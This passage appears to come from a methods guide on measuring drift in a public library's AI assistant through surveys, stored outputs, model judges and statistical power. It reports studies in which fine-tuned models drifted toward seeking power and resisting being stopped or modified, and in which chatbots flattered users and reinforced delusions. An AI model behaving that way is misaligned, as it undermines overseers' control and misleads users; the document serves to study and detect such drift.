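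Weighting cannot supply the opinions of people the survey didn't reach. Suppose half of the town's older residents are offline, the survey reached only the other half, and 40% of the offline half would have approved. True approval is then 50% among older residents and 71% in the whole town. The library would still report 74%, because it gave extra weight to older residents who are online, and they approve more often than those who are offline.

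### Estimates for small groups

With only a dozen respondents in some groups, ordinary averages jump about from round to round. Multilevel regression with poststratification, or MRP, steadies them by using what the survey shows about similar people. The library divides residents into cells, such as Polish speakers over 65 in the north of the town, and fits a model of the probability $p_j$ that someone in cell $j$ approves:

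$$\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}=\beta+a_{\text{age}(j)}+b_{\text{language}(j)}+c_{\text{district}(j)}$$

Here $\beta$ is the general level, and the other terms are adjustments for age, language and district. The regression is multilevel because it treats the adjustments of each kind as a family. It estimates how much they usually vary, and pulls any adjustment that rests on few answers towards the average. In the poststratification step, the library multiplies each cell's predicted approval by $N_j$, the number of residents in that cell, and divides the sum by the total number of residents:

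$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_j N_j\,p_j}{\sum_j N_j}$$

The pull towards the average works roughly like adding imaginary respondents. Suppose 4 of 12 Polish-speaking respondents approve, or 33%, while the rest of the survey suggests 70% for people like them. If the pull is equivalent to 24 imaginary respondents, the estimate is (4 + 0.7 × 24)/36, or 58%. With 120 real respondents, 40 of them approving, the estimate would be 39%.

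Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, measured how much this helps. He drew samples of 50 to 800 people from a Korean media survey and used them to estimate how many men and women in each of seven age bands used services such as YouTube. He compared the estimates with results from the full survey of 8,675 people. A multilevel model with 100 respondents was about as accurate as simple group averages with 400. But the model's uncertainty ranges were too narrow and contained the right answer less often as the samples grew. Kim estimated figures only for the groups, so the study tested the regression but not the step that combines groups into a total.

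MRP probably works better for estimating media habits than values. Age, for example, is likely to be a good predictor of who watches short videos but a poor predictor of who finds an answer about Hinduism fair. Kim cites earlier work on 89 issues in which MRP's advantage depended on strong predictors and an adequate sample. MRP also needs accurate population counts and, like ordinary weighting, gives inaccurate estimates when the people who answer differ from others in their cell.

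The model's estimate can also hide drift. If an update has made the assistant's Polish answers worse, the 33% may be accurate, but the estimate will still be 58% because the model is built on the assumption that Polish speakers resemble everyone else. The library should publish the raw count beside the estimate and recruit more Polish speakers when the two differ.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) describes a related method that could help with the thumbs votes. It groups interactions by text similarity and models which ones get rated, then estimates quality for each group. The method still relies on an assumption about people who didn't give ratings, and a random survey is one way to check it.

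### What existing programmes repeat

The *Global Dialogues*, run by the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), are among the few public surveys on AI that regularly return to the same subjects. Participants spend 15 to 60 minutes on Remesh, a platform where they answer survey questions, write their own responses and vote on other people's. CIP designed the programme to repeat a core set of questions in every round and to add scenarios about how models should respond.

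Seven rounds have had between 971 and 1,280 participants each, from roughly 55 to 65 countries. Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, checked how well these samples match the world's population. Gender balance was almost perfect. But after weighting by country, gender and age together, the average round of 1,075 people had an effective sample size of only about 189. Weighting cuts the effective size to a third, and their formula also leaves out respondents who match no group in the population data, who by their figures must be nearly half. A result near 50% would have a margin of error of seven points instead of three. Hadfield lists a CIP address, which makes this a frank assessment.

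Recruitment can also shift the results. Prolific, the company that recruits participants, sets quotas by region. Where people are hard to reach, it admits participants from any country in the region, first come, first served. A region's answers could therefore change between rounds because its participants came from a different mix of countries.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asks some questions repeatedly. Its *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports three rounds, from March to August 2025, of a question on whether AI could make better decisions for people than their government representatives. Anyone following such a trend needs the exact wording of each question. In CIP's *How the World Lives with AI*, 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions, and 58% trusted chatbots more than elected representatives. But *Democracy and AI*, CIP's review of 2025, links the 58% to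 the claim that AI could make better decisions than local elected representatives. A reader who took the 37% and 58% as answers to the same question could wrongly infer a rise of 21 points.

Other programmes repeat questions more often but ask about AI in general. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected metaphors for AI from about 1,000 Americans a month, though technical problems left gaps of up to three months. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) describes how the polling company Morning Consult asks whether people trust AI brands to do the right thing. *Public Opinion* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), tracks agreement with statements about AI, including that AI products make people nervous.

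| Programme | Sample | Repetition | What people judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3,000 adults in each of five countries | Once | Replies to fixed prompts |
| Global Dialogues | About 1,000 people a round | Seven rounds | Mainly use of AI, trust and expectations |
| *From tools to thieves* | About 1,000 Americans a month | 12 months of data | AI in general |
| Morning Consult | 700 to 5,000 surveys a month per brand and country | Continuous | AI brands |
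| Stanford HAI | People in more than 30 countries | 2022 to 2025 | AI products in general |

Of these, only the five-country study had people judge specific outputs at any scale, and it did so only once. The library can learn from the repeated surveys that the public has grown more nervous about AI, which would help explain harsher ratings, but it can't use them to show that its assistant has become less fair, because people's trust in chatbots can change without any change in the replies.

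### Finding the questions nobody thought to ask

A fixed questionnaire can measure only the problems its designers had in mind. Suppose the library invites members of a mosque to a focus group, a guided discussion among about eight people. One of them says the assistant adds a health warning to every answer about fasting in Ramadan. Others agree, and someone asks whether it does the same for Lent. The library can then add a pair of requests, one about each fast, to the pairs it uses to check equal treatment.

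Zhang and colleagues took a similar step before their main survey. About 200 people in each country judged replies to a few prompts on Remesh, and anyone who liked none of them could describe a better one. Participants also wrote ideal replies to four more prompts. The researchers sorted these ideal replies by the values they expressed and used the results to decide which contrasts to emphasise in the main survey.

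Small group discussions are useful for finding problems but give poor estimates of how common they are. If one resident in ten has noticed a problem, three groups of eight randomly chosen people have a 92% chance of including at least one who has. But if three of the 24 people mention it, the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 32%. The real uncertainty is greater still, because people in a group influence one another and some keep quiet. Open community forums give even worse estimates because the people who come are those who already care.

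Collective dialogues on Remesh combine discussion with votes from hundreds of people. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) explains that participants vote on whether they agree with other people's responses and choose between pairs of them. Each person then sees what share of the group agreed with their response. Seeing this result can prompt people to reconsider, but it also means their later answers are no longer independent.

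Deliberative meetings can produce test material as well as opinions. CIP brought together about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives to work out what political bias in AI means, and reports more than 70% agreement across the groups. The process produced 400 prompts and 107 evaluation criteria. People who have deliberated no longer judge like ordinary residents, so the library should have others rate the replies to such prompts. It should add any new questions at the end of the survey, so that answers to the existing questions stay comparable with earlier rounds.

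### Reporting disagreement

Suppose the next round brings these weighted results:

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Over 65 (30% of residents) | 60% | 46% |
| Everyone else (70%) | 80% | 86% |
| Whole town | 74% | 74% |

The gap between the age groups has doubled from 20 to 40 points, but the figure for the whole town hasn't changed. The library should show each age group separately in its main chart, with the number of respondents and the margin of error. If there were only 100 older respondents each year, chance could account for a change of nearly 14 points, so the fall in their figure would be barely convincing. With 300, chance could account for about eight points.

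*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that dividing people into finer groups is informative only when there are enough data to support the estimates, and that overlapping groups can't simply be added together. An older Catholic tenant belongs in three rows of the report, so adding those rows would count that person three times. The library should choose its groups before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to report only the groups whose results happened to change.

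People within a group also disagree. In the five-country study, the sharpest contrasts were between people of the same nationality, so a report with one number per country would have missed most of them. If 46% of older residents approve, they may be split about evenly on every reply, or about half of them may like nearly all the replies and the rest almost none. The library can tell these cases apart by publishing the spread of individual scores. In the second case, it can then find out what the dissatisfied residents have in common.

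### Consent, pay and trust

A panel requires more from its members than a single survey does, because the library has to link each person's answers over several years. Before joining, people should know how long that link will last, who can see it and how to leave. A separate recruiter can hold the names and pass on only code numbers to the library. In the invitation, the library should also warn people that judging descriptions of their own faith will reveal their religion.

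The library should pay people for their time, since residents who never use the assistant have little other reason to judge its replies. For Community Alignment, a collection of human preferences separate from the 15,000-person survey, Zhang and colleagues hired 3,603 people through a vendor that paid $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. They still didn't get the sample they wanted. In India, 69% of participants were men. People over 55 struggled with the software and often needed help by video call. Participants needed some English to follow the instructions, which made it harder to recruit people with less education. The team ran a second wave to fill some of the gaps, but could balance only a subset of 2,215 people by age, gender and ethnicity.

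Tired participants click without reading. Zhang and colleagues included attention tests in which only one of the four replies was relevant to the prompt, and over the whole project they removed more than 350 people who failed quality checks. Before removing anyone who fails such a test, the library should make sure that they didn't just have trouble with the screen, or it will remove older residents it worked hard to recruit. Each person sees the replies in a different order, so the library can also compare early and late ratings of the same reply. If the late ratings vary much less, the survey is too long.

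Distrust is harder to handle, because the people who feel it most are the least likely to answer. In CIP's surveys, 55% of people said they trusted AI chatbots but only about 34% trusted AI companies, so an invitation with the vendor's name on it may discourage some residents from responding. A tenants' association or a congregation could help write the questions and present the results. The library could also phone some of the people who ignored the invitation and ask one question from the survey, to get at least a rough idea of how they differ from those who responded. People will be more willing to return for a second round if the library tells them what it changed after the first.

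### Replacing respondents with simulated ones

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, while a language model can answer any number of questions as a simulated respondent, such as a 70-year-old Catholic tenant. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) notes that several companies now sell access to simulated respondents. Early results were encouraging. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which researchers gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real participants in an American election survey. The model's answers correlated with the human ones at 0.90 to 0.94.

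Later tests of simulated respondents have been less favorable. Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo (2025), in *Synthetic social data*, had six models answer 15 questions on economics and wellbeing as people from Britain, Argentina, the United States and China. The models' averages differed significantly from the human ones in 94.4% of comparisons. With large samples, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so their other test is more useful. They drew small groups of real people at random and checked whether the group's average or the simulated one was closer to the true average. A single person's answer was closer 47.5% of the time, the average of two people was closer 60.8% of the time, and the average of 16 people was closer more than 86% of the time. For questions like these, asking 16 residents would usually give a more accurate average than simulating any number of them.

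Averages are also the easier part to simulate. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) cites research in which simulated answers matched some totals but had the wrong amount of variation and the wrong relationships between questions. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which included recent models such as GPT-5.4-mini, tested such relationships directly. The study used simulated respondents to learn how people's attitudes and engagement predict their performance, then applied the result to real people. On average, the predictions were worse than guessing the average score for everyone. Simulated answers could easily mislead a library that wanted to know which residents had become dissatisfied and why.

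Kim's Korean study compared simulated respondents with the statistical methods they might replace. None of the planned ways of using them had a reliable advantage over the multilevel model. The simulated "teenagers" were all 19, the youngest age in the persona set, while the real survey's teenage group started at ten. In an analysis added afterwards, Kim included the simulated answers in the multilevel model as an extra predictor. This improved estimates for groups with no real respondents, at every sample size with one language model and at the smallest sizes with another. That result needs a planned test before anyone relies on it.

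Drift makes simulated residents harder to rely on. If the town's opinion of a housing estate turns after a council vote in March, a model trained the previous autumn won't reflect the change. And if the vendor replaces the model behind both the assistant and the simulated residents, the assistant's outputs and the simulated ratings of them will change at the same time, possibly in the same direction. The library could test the simulation against real opinion each year, much as Agnew, CIP's research director, describes using Global Dialogues data to check how well models predict what different groups will say, but it would need fresh answers from real people. Simulated respondents are more useful before a round begins, when staff can use them to test the form for confusing questions and then try the revised version with a few actual residents.

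## Separating a change in the outputs from a change in the judges

Suppose a panel of residents accepted 82% of the library assistant's replies last spring, and a comparable panel accepts 76% this spring. (As before, the library's figures are invented.) The assistant may have become worse, residents may have become harder to please, or both. We can't tell from the two scores alone, because the replies and the judges both changed between rounds. The library can save the replies from each round, although it can't keep its residents from changing.

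### The fixed comparison set

A fixed comparison set is a collection of prompts and the outputs the assistant gave to them when monitoring began. The library keeps both unchanged. In each later round, it sends the same prompts to the current assistant and mixes the new outputs with the old ones. Residents then judge all the outputs without knowing which are old and which are new.

The library might choose 400 prompts from real conversations, with the patrons' consent, half of them on contested subjects. The assistant can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the library should store several outputs per prompt. With each output, it should keep the same version details as it does with a rating, along with the documents the assistant retrieved and its settings, including whether the model reasoned before answering. Each resident should see only one reply to a prompt, because someone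 who saw both an older and a newer reply would look for differences and guess which was newer.

The library has to send the prompts through the website that its patrons use. Many models are also available through an API, a channel for other programs, and testing there takes less work because software can send the prompts. But the same model may behave differently through the API. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 56 conversations with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, half on the website and half through the API. They counted harmful behaviours, such as flattering the user or reinforcing a delusion, and weighted each by its strength. ChatGPT-4o scored nearly twice as high through the API as on the website, although OpenAI presents the two versions as identical or very close. The difference for ChatGPT-5 was smaller and in the opposite direction, so the library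 couldn't apply one standard correction to API results.

Some changes show only over a long conversation. On the website, the two models referred users to outside help about equally often overall, but ChatGPT-4o's referrals peaked around the fourth turn and then declined, while ChatGPT-5's increased as the conversation went on. A set of single questions would miss that difference. Kirgis and colleagues had another model, Kimi K2, play the user for 20 turns. If the library does the same, it also has to keep the simulated patron unchanged, or a change in how the patron asks questions could be mistaken for a change in the model's answers.

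A regression test is a check that engineers repeat after every change. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, recommend regression-testing the behaviour of general-purpose assistants across updates. The fixed comparison set adds human judges to such a test and also tests whether the judges have changed.

### Dividing the fall

This year's panel judges both sets of outputs:

| | Old outputs | New outputs |
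|---|---|---|
| Last year's panel | 82% accepted | Did not exist yet |
| This year's panel | 79% accepted | 76% accepted |

The old outputs haven't changed by a word, so the fall from 82% to 79% comes from the judges. The same residents, in the same round, accept only 76% of the new outputs, and that further fall comes from the assistant:

$$76-82=\underbrace{(79-82)}_{\text{judges: }-3}+\underbrace{(76-79)}_{\text{outputs: }-3}$$

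Without the stored outputs, the library might have blamed its vendor for all six points. Changes can also cancel out. If the new outputs had been three points better and the residents three points stricter, the score would have stayed at 82% without revealing either change.

The empty cell in the table matters because it would show how far the outputs have moved by last year's standards. Suppose residents have become stricter mainly about one-sided replies, and the new outputs contain more of them. Last year's panel would have minded those replies less, and might have accepted 80% of the new outputs. The assistant has then got worse by two points on last year's standards and by three on this year's. Both figures are correct, so the library should make clear which standard it used. (Whether it ought to follow the stricter judges is a separate decision.)

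Either three-point difference could also be chance. A null test compares two samples from an unchanged system, so any difference between them must be chance. To run one, the library collects two sets of outputs from the same version of the assistant, mixes them together and has the panel rate them. If such pairs usually differ by about one point, a three-point fall deserves attention, but if they often differ by three, the fall may be chance. The library needs a similar test for the judges. It can split one panel at random and compare how the two halves rate the same old outputs.

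### How the comparison can fail

The division assumes that the two panels are comparable. If this year's panel has more tenants, and tenants are stricter, some of the three points attributed to the judges come from who was recruited, not from residents changing their minds. Weighting can correct for differences the library has recorded. A better check is to look separately at people who served in both rounds, although they may have become stricter through practice.

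Judging conditions also have to stay the same. An old reply may look better than it did last year because it now appears among worse ones. Last year's panel saw no new outputs, so this effect could hide some of the judges' increased strictness. The library can test for it by giving a small random group of judges only old outputs. If that group accepts 77% of the old outputs and the main panel accepts 79%, the new outputs have probably made the old ones look better.

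Old replies can also become wrong. Last year's answer about a housing benefit may quote a payment that the government has since raised. Residents would be right to mark it down, but in the comparison they would appear to have become stricter. The new outputs would also look better because they quote the current amount, which could hide a real decline in fairness. The library should keep prompts with short-lived answers in a separate group and have staff check those answers against the facts at the time of writing. The main set should consist of prompts for which a good answer this year would still be good next year.

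Over time, the set may stop resembling what patrons ask. If half of next year's contested questions concern a new housing estate, a set chosen before anyone proposed the estate can't show how the assistant handles them. But if the library replaced the old prompts, it would lose the comparison with the first year. It should keep the original 400 and add perhaps 100 recent prompts each year, with their own stored outputs and baseline. If scores hold steady on the original prompts from one year to the next but fall on the added ones, the assistant may have become worse at subjects the original set doesn't cover.

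If staff adjust the system prompt until the assistant does well on the 400 prompts, or the vendor trains on them, the scores will improve more than the service does. The library should therefore give its vendor examples of the faults it finds, but not the prompts themselves.

### Adjusting for a changed mix of requests and users

Every version of the assistant answers the same prompts in the fixed set, so a changed score there can't come from a change in the prompts. The ratings patrons give on the website can change because patrons are asking for different things. The mix of requests can change quickly in a real service. Kirgis and colleagues cite OpenAI's analysis from September 2025, which found that 70% of consumer use of ChatGPT had nothing to do with work, and that this share had risen quickly over the previous year.

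Suppose patrons' ratings fall from 84% to 76% while more of them ask about official forms:

| | Share of ratings, last year | Approval, last year | Share of ratings, this year | Approval, this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books and catalogue | 80% | 90% | 60% | 88% |
| Official forms | 20% | 60% | 40% | 58% |
| All | 100% | 84% | 100% | 76% |

The library can calculate what this year's approval would have been with last year's mix. It multiplies each topic's new approval rate, $a_k$, by that topic's old share, $w_k$:

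$$\sum_k w_k^{\text{old}}\,a_k^{\text{new}}=0.8\times 88+0.2\times 58=82$$

Adjusted approval is 82%, so two points of the eight-point drop come from lower approval within the topics and six from the growth in questions about forms. The adjustment uses the same arithmetic as survey weighting, applied to requests. The library still has to find out whether the two-point drop comes from the outputs, the judges or how it asked for feedback.

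The library can do the same for different kinds of users, such as new and returning patrons or speakers of different languages. When topics and users have both changed, it has to group the feedback by both at once, because new patrons may ask mainly about forms and may also be harder to please. These groups soon become too small for simple averages, and the library may need the kind of multilevel model it used for small groups in its survey.

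An adjustment corrects only for changes in the categories' shares, not for changes within them. The "official forms" category might have covered library cards last year and disability benefits this year. Its share could stay at 20% while the requests became much harder. Splitting the category would reveal this if the library stored enough detail to sort last year's conversations the same way. A subject that nobody asked about last year has no old share to use, so the library has to report it separately.

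Adjusting for the mix can also hide damage the assistant has caused. If its answers about Islam are poor and Muslim patrons stop asking, the subject's share of the ratings falls. A score that uses last year's mix still gives the subject its old weight, but the few patrons who still ask may be the ones who mind the answers least. The library should chart the mix itself, because a sudden loss of questions from one group may be the clearest sign that something is wrong.

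### Testing whether the question still means the same thing

So far, "stricter" has meant that residents keep the same idea of a fair reply but hold replies to a higher standard. They may instead have changed their idea of fairness. Planted faults can help distinguish the two. The library writes a few sound replies and makes two faulty copies of each, one with a rude sentence added and one that omits one side of a dispute. Every round includes all three versions, but each resident sees only one version of any reply.

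| Share of residents who call the reply fair | First year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reply | 85% | 85% |
| Same reply with a rude sentence | 50% | 75% |
| Same reply with one side missing | 75% | 50% |

The average is 70% in both years, but residents now understand the question differently. They first used "fair" mainly to judge politeness, and now use it mainly to judge balance. If scores for both planted faults had fallen by the same number of points, the more natural explanation would be that residents had become stricter in general. To help confirm the result, the library can interview a dozen people each year and ask them to put the question in their own words, as it did when it first tested its questions.

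The same problem arises between groups. Suppose Polish speakers accept fewer replies than English speakers. The Polish replies may be worse, Polish speakers may have different standards, or the Polish word for "acceptable" may imply a higher standard than the English one. To test the last explanation, the library can recruit bilingual residents and randomly assign them a Polish or an English questionnaire about the same replies. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a gap that persists would come from the questionnaire's language.

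Statisticians call the property that the library needs measurement invariance. A common model treats a person's answer $x$ to a survey question as

$$x=\tau+\lambda\eta+\varepsilon$$

where $\eta$ is the person's underlying judgement, $\lambda$ is how strongly the answer responds to that judgement, $\tau$ is a constant that belongs to the question, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else. To compare the averages of two groups, or of two years, the library needs $\tau$ and $\lambda$ to be the same for both. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and both groups have an average judgement of 3.5 on a five-point scale. If $\tau$ is 0 for English speakers and −0.5 for Polish speakers, their average answers will be 3.5 and 3.0. The half-point gap comes entirely from the question.

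A single question is not enough to estimate $\tau$ and $\lambda$, because the model also has to estimate $\eta$. The library would need at least three or four questions about the same judgement and a few hundred answers from each group. It could collect these in the yearly survey, but not in a pop-up form. If one question shifts and the others stay stable, the library can continue the comparison with the stable ones.

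Sometimes the library will have to change a question, for example because a word has become offensive. For one round, it should randomly assign half the panel the old wording and half the new. If 79% accept the replies under the old wording and 83% under the new, the new wording adds about four percentage points. After checking that this gap is similar across topics and groups, the library can use it to connect results from before and after the change.

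### What comparisons of model versions have found

Chen, Zaharia and Zou brought wide attention to changes in deployed models by comparing the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that they found large changes on several tasks. When they asked the same version again, an early form of null test, the disagreement was only 2.8% and 7.0%. A change of 30 points would clearly exceed those figures, while a change of five might not.

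More recent work covers values as well as ability. According to Kaplan, Naser (2026) traced changes in moral values across released versions of 14 models. *The Moving Target* compares three successive generations of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma), using five tests related to trust, three prompt wordings and 36,000 individual results. Scores changed between neighbouring generations by much more than would be expected by chance if the results were independent. This held when the researchers left out any one test or family. Some change is unsurprising because each generation was a new release, but an organisation that quotes a score from an earlier version may be describing a noticeably different model.

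Broad moral profiles may be more stable. *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, 2026) tested six language model platforms with short moral scenarios and found mostly stable profiles. This is consistent with the audit, because a model could keep the same general ranking of loyalty, fairness and care while changing how it answers particular questions. For the library, a stable profile on general scenarios would be weak evidence that the assistant still describes local disputes fairly.

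*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) adds a human baseline. It gave models 116 scenarios that a nationally representative sample of Americans had already judged, and found that each provider's larger, more capable models were further from the human answers. Every model was compared with the same human answers, so the differences in their results must come from the models. But because the human answers are fixed, the comparison can't show whether Americans would judge the scenarios the same way today. The library's stored outputs are there to detect that kind of change in the judges.

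The largest change was in ChatGPT-5. SpiralBench tests models with a simulated user who talks about conspiracies, delusions and similar subjects. Its developer ran 14 of the test's conversations through the API in mid-August 2025, and Kirgis and colleagues repeated them in early October under the same model name. In August, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour (such as pushing back or suggesting outside help). By October, the ratio had roughly reversed.

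A change of judge can't explain this, because the same dated version of GPT-5 graded both rounds. ChatGPT-4o gave about the same results in both rounds, which makes a change in the general set-up a less likely explanation. But 14 conversations is a small sample, and the simulated user's messages depended on the model's replies, so a small early difference could grow over 20 turns. Kaplan points out that neither this study nor those by Chen and colleagues and by Naser reports the smallest change it could have detected. That omission casts little doubt on a complete reversal, though it would matter a great deal for a claim that nothing had changed.

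### Testing the instrument itself

As a remedy, Kaplan, a Stanford lecturer, proposed in an October 2026 preprint testing the measuring procedure before using it to test a model. His self-interest questions tested whether a model declined power or resources beyond what its task required, and his oversight questions tested whether it accepted being stopped or modified. Each set had 30 basic questions, with six wordings of each. To test whether a model refused harmful requests, he used 35 requests from HarmBench, an existing test. Another model, which Kaplan calls the classifier, sorted the replies into aligned and not aligned.

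He then compared versions of a model question by question. This pairing removes much of the variation caused by some questions being harder than others. The six wordings of a question tend to produce similar answers, so he counted each basic question, not each wording, as one independent piece of evidence. Treating all 180 prompts as independent would have made the results look more certain than they were.

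For the null test, each of 40 model set-ups answered every prompt twice. On self-interest, the share of aligned replies typically differed by about three percentage points between the two samples. The difference was statistically significant in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance at the usual 5% level. When the classifier scored 600 stored replies again, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. The classifier accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variation in the main comparisons, and the models' own randomness accounted for most of the rest. Adding questions would therefore improve Kaplan's precision more than using a better classifier would.

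He also made models drift by known amounts. He trained Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, two small open models, on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of the answers that gave subtly harmful advice. Each result was a comparison with the same model trained only on correct advice, so it showed the effect of the harmful content and not of extra training in general. Qwen can reason step by step before it answers, and Kaplan tested it with this setting on and off. The table gives the change in aligned answers on self-interest, in percentage points:

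| Harmful share of the training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama, which has no reasoning stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen's answers showed no detectable change until harmful advice made up 90% of the training set, although the same trained model's answers changed steadily as the harmful share rose when reasoning was off. Readings of its internal activity also moved with the harmful share, reaching 71% of their full shift on power-seeking when three quarters of the training answers were harmful. In a separate experiment at that level, about 256 tokens (words or word fragments) of reasoning reduced the drop from 21 points to 5.

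Kaplan found little sign that the model reasoned its way to a bad position and then hid it, since the reasoning was aligned about as often as the answers. One possible explanation is that the medical examples contained no reasoning, so the training mainly changed how Qwen answered without it. Reasoning may also give the developer's original safety training more chance to influence the answer.

With up to 75% harmful advice, Qwen's outputs showed no detectable drift on self-interest as long as reasoning stayed on. But an operator could switch reasoning off to save money and get a very different service from the same weights. The library should record the reasoning setting with every stored output and, if the vendor allows it, run its fixed set with reasoning on and off. The results with patrons' usual setting describe the present service, and the other results can show in advance what a cheaper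 setting might expose.

An overall score would also have missed the change. In a preliminary run across seven tendencies, training on harmful advice lowered the combined score by only 2.6 points, well within the range of chance, even though self-interest fell by about 18 points. Kaplan had picked out self-interest because of its large fall. Choosing a result that way tends to exaggerate the effect, so he wrote new questions for the main experiment, where the fall was 12 points. A combined score can hide a large fall, which is one more reason for the library to keep its three items on respect separate. It should also check a surprising fall with different prompts from those used to find it.

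When Kaplan found no change, he calculated how large a change he could have missed. With reasoning on, modifying the model with three-quarters harmful advice had shifted its self-interest score by no more than about three points in either direction. The smallest change he could reliably detect was also about three points for that model, but 6.5 to 11 points in comparisons where the answers varied more. Halving the smallest detectable change would take four times as many questions. The unmodified model's scores also varied by up to three points between servers.

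Kaplan's procedure is more useful to the library than his figures. He tested two small models and caused the drift himself, so nobody knows how well his questions would detect a vendor's routine update to a much larger one. He also chose only questions whose right answer no reasonable reviewer would dispute, although community values largely concern questions that people do dispute. No residents judged the replies, and the classifier's small share of the variation tells us little about how much a human panel would add. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, two research assistants graded the same conversations, and their scores for individual behaviours correlated at only 0.41. A library whose judges agreed this weakly would need more judges for each reply, as well as more prompts.

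The library can create known doses without training a model, by mixing one-sided replies into batches of sound ones. Suppose residents accept 86% of sound replies on contested subjects and 46% of one-sided ones. They should then accept 82% of a batch of 200 replies if 20 are one-sided, and 78% if 40 are. This is the doubling, from one reply in ten to one in five, that no single patron could notice at the start. If the panel's scores for the two batches don't differ clearly, the programme is too weak to detect the change it was built for.

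### What model judges add, and what happens when someone replaces one

A panel of residents can judge a few hundred replies once or twice a year, while a language model following the library's written principles can judge thousands every week and help staff find out when a change began. If staff save an open model's weights and keep its instructions unchanged, it will also apply the same standards next year, which residents can't do if their opinions have changed.

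That offers a way to estimate the empty cell in the four-way comparison. Last year, the library could have adjusted a model judge until its decisions closely matched the panel's, including the 82% acceptance rate. If the same judge now accepts 80% of the new outputs, the assistant's acceptance rate by last year's standards has fallen by about two points. The estimate could be wrong, because the model learned to imitate residents' reactions to old outputs and may misjudge a kind of fault that the panel never saw.

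Kaplan argues that a judge can help detect drift even if it is less capable than the model it judges, because biases that stay the same before and after a change cancel out in the comparison. This is mostly right, but a judge that misses some faults will understate a change, as the library's raters did with planted faults. Kaplan's classifier for medical advice identified 77% of known harmful answers and labelled every correct one as safe, so it would detect only about three quarters of any increase in harmful answers.

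A judge's bias can change the scores even when the bias itself stays constant. Suppose a judge always favours long replies and an update makes the assistant wordier. The assistant's score will rise even though the judge hasn't changed and the answers are no fairer. The library can look for this by comparing old and new outputs of similar length, and by asking residents to judge a random sample of the replies the judge model has scored. In every round, it should check whether the gap between the model's decisions and the residents' has changed, particularly for small groups whose views the model may predict poorly.

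Replacing the judge causes a more obvious problem. Suppose the old judge accepts 82% of the stored outputs, and the library moves to a newer model that accepts 77% of the same outputs. A chart that joined the two series would show a fall of five points without any change in the assistant. Before it retires the old judge, the library should have both judge the same old and new outputs:

| | Old outputs | New outputs | Change |
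|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 82% | 80% | −2 |
| New judge | 77% | 75% | −2 |

Both judges find the same two-point fall, although they disagree about the level. The library can't rely on adding five points to every later score, because the new judge might be stricter only about religion, for example, or only in Polish. The library should rescore the stored outputs with the new judge and start a new series from those scores. Kaplan likewise advises organisations to keep every reply so that they can apply a better scorer later.

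A vendor can also change a judge without changing the judge's name, just as it can with an assistant. The library should therefore use a dated version of the judge, or a model it runs itself, and have the judge rescore a few hundred stored replies before each round. If the judge normally repeats 98% of its earlier decisions and suddenly repeats only 90%, the library should investigate the judge before the assistant. It should be especially careful if both come from the same vendor, because an update could make the assistant more flattering and the judge more tolerant of flattery at the same time.

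## Separating slow drift from chance

The library's score will vary a little from week to week even if the assistant, the judges and the questions all stay the same. The buttons on its website collect 920 ratings in a typical week, of which 78.3% are positive. (These figures, like all the library's, are invented.) Suppose the positive share starts to fall by a quarter of a percentage point a week, or 13 points a year. Staff who check the chart every Monday need to know how soon they could notice the decline.

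### How many ratings it takes to see a small fall

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured result and the true value when only chance separates them. For a share $p$ of $n$ independent ratings, it is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.783\times 0.217}{920}}\approx 0.0136$$

or 1.36 percentage points. Two separate weeks both vary, so the standard error of the difference between them is larger by a factor of $\sqrt 2$, about 1.9 points. Neighbouring weeks will often differ by two points when nothing has happened. A real fall of 0.25 points is far too small to see from one week to the next.

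Longer periods give more precise results. To work out how long they must be, the library has to choose how often it will tolerate a false alarm, usually 5% of the time, and how often it wants to catch a real change, usually 80% (the test's power). It then needs this many ratings in each period:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

A difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level, and the extra margin of 0.84 raises the power to 80%. Detecting a fall from 78.3% to 76.3% requires about 6,900 ratings in each period, or seven to eight weeks of votes. Detecting a one-point fall would require about four times as many ratings.

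The two numbers add up to 2.8, so Kaplan defines the smallest drift his tests can detect as 2.8 standard errors of the difference. He multiplies that figure by 1.16 for 90% power and by 1.29 for 95%. An organisation that considers a missed change worse than a false alarm can choose higher power, but 95% would require about two thirds more ratings.

When drift is slow, the approval score also keeps falling while the library collects the data. If it falls by a quarter of a point a week, two consecutive eight-week periods differ by two points on average. The library would need 16 weeks of data to compare them, and by then approval would have fallen by four points.

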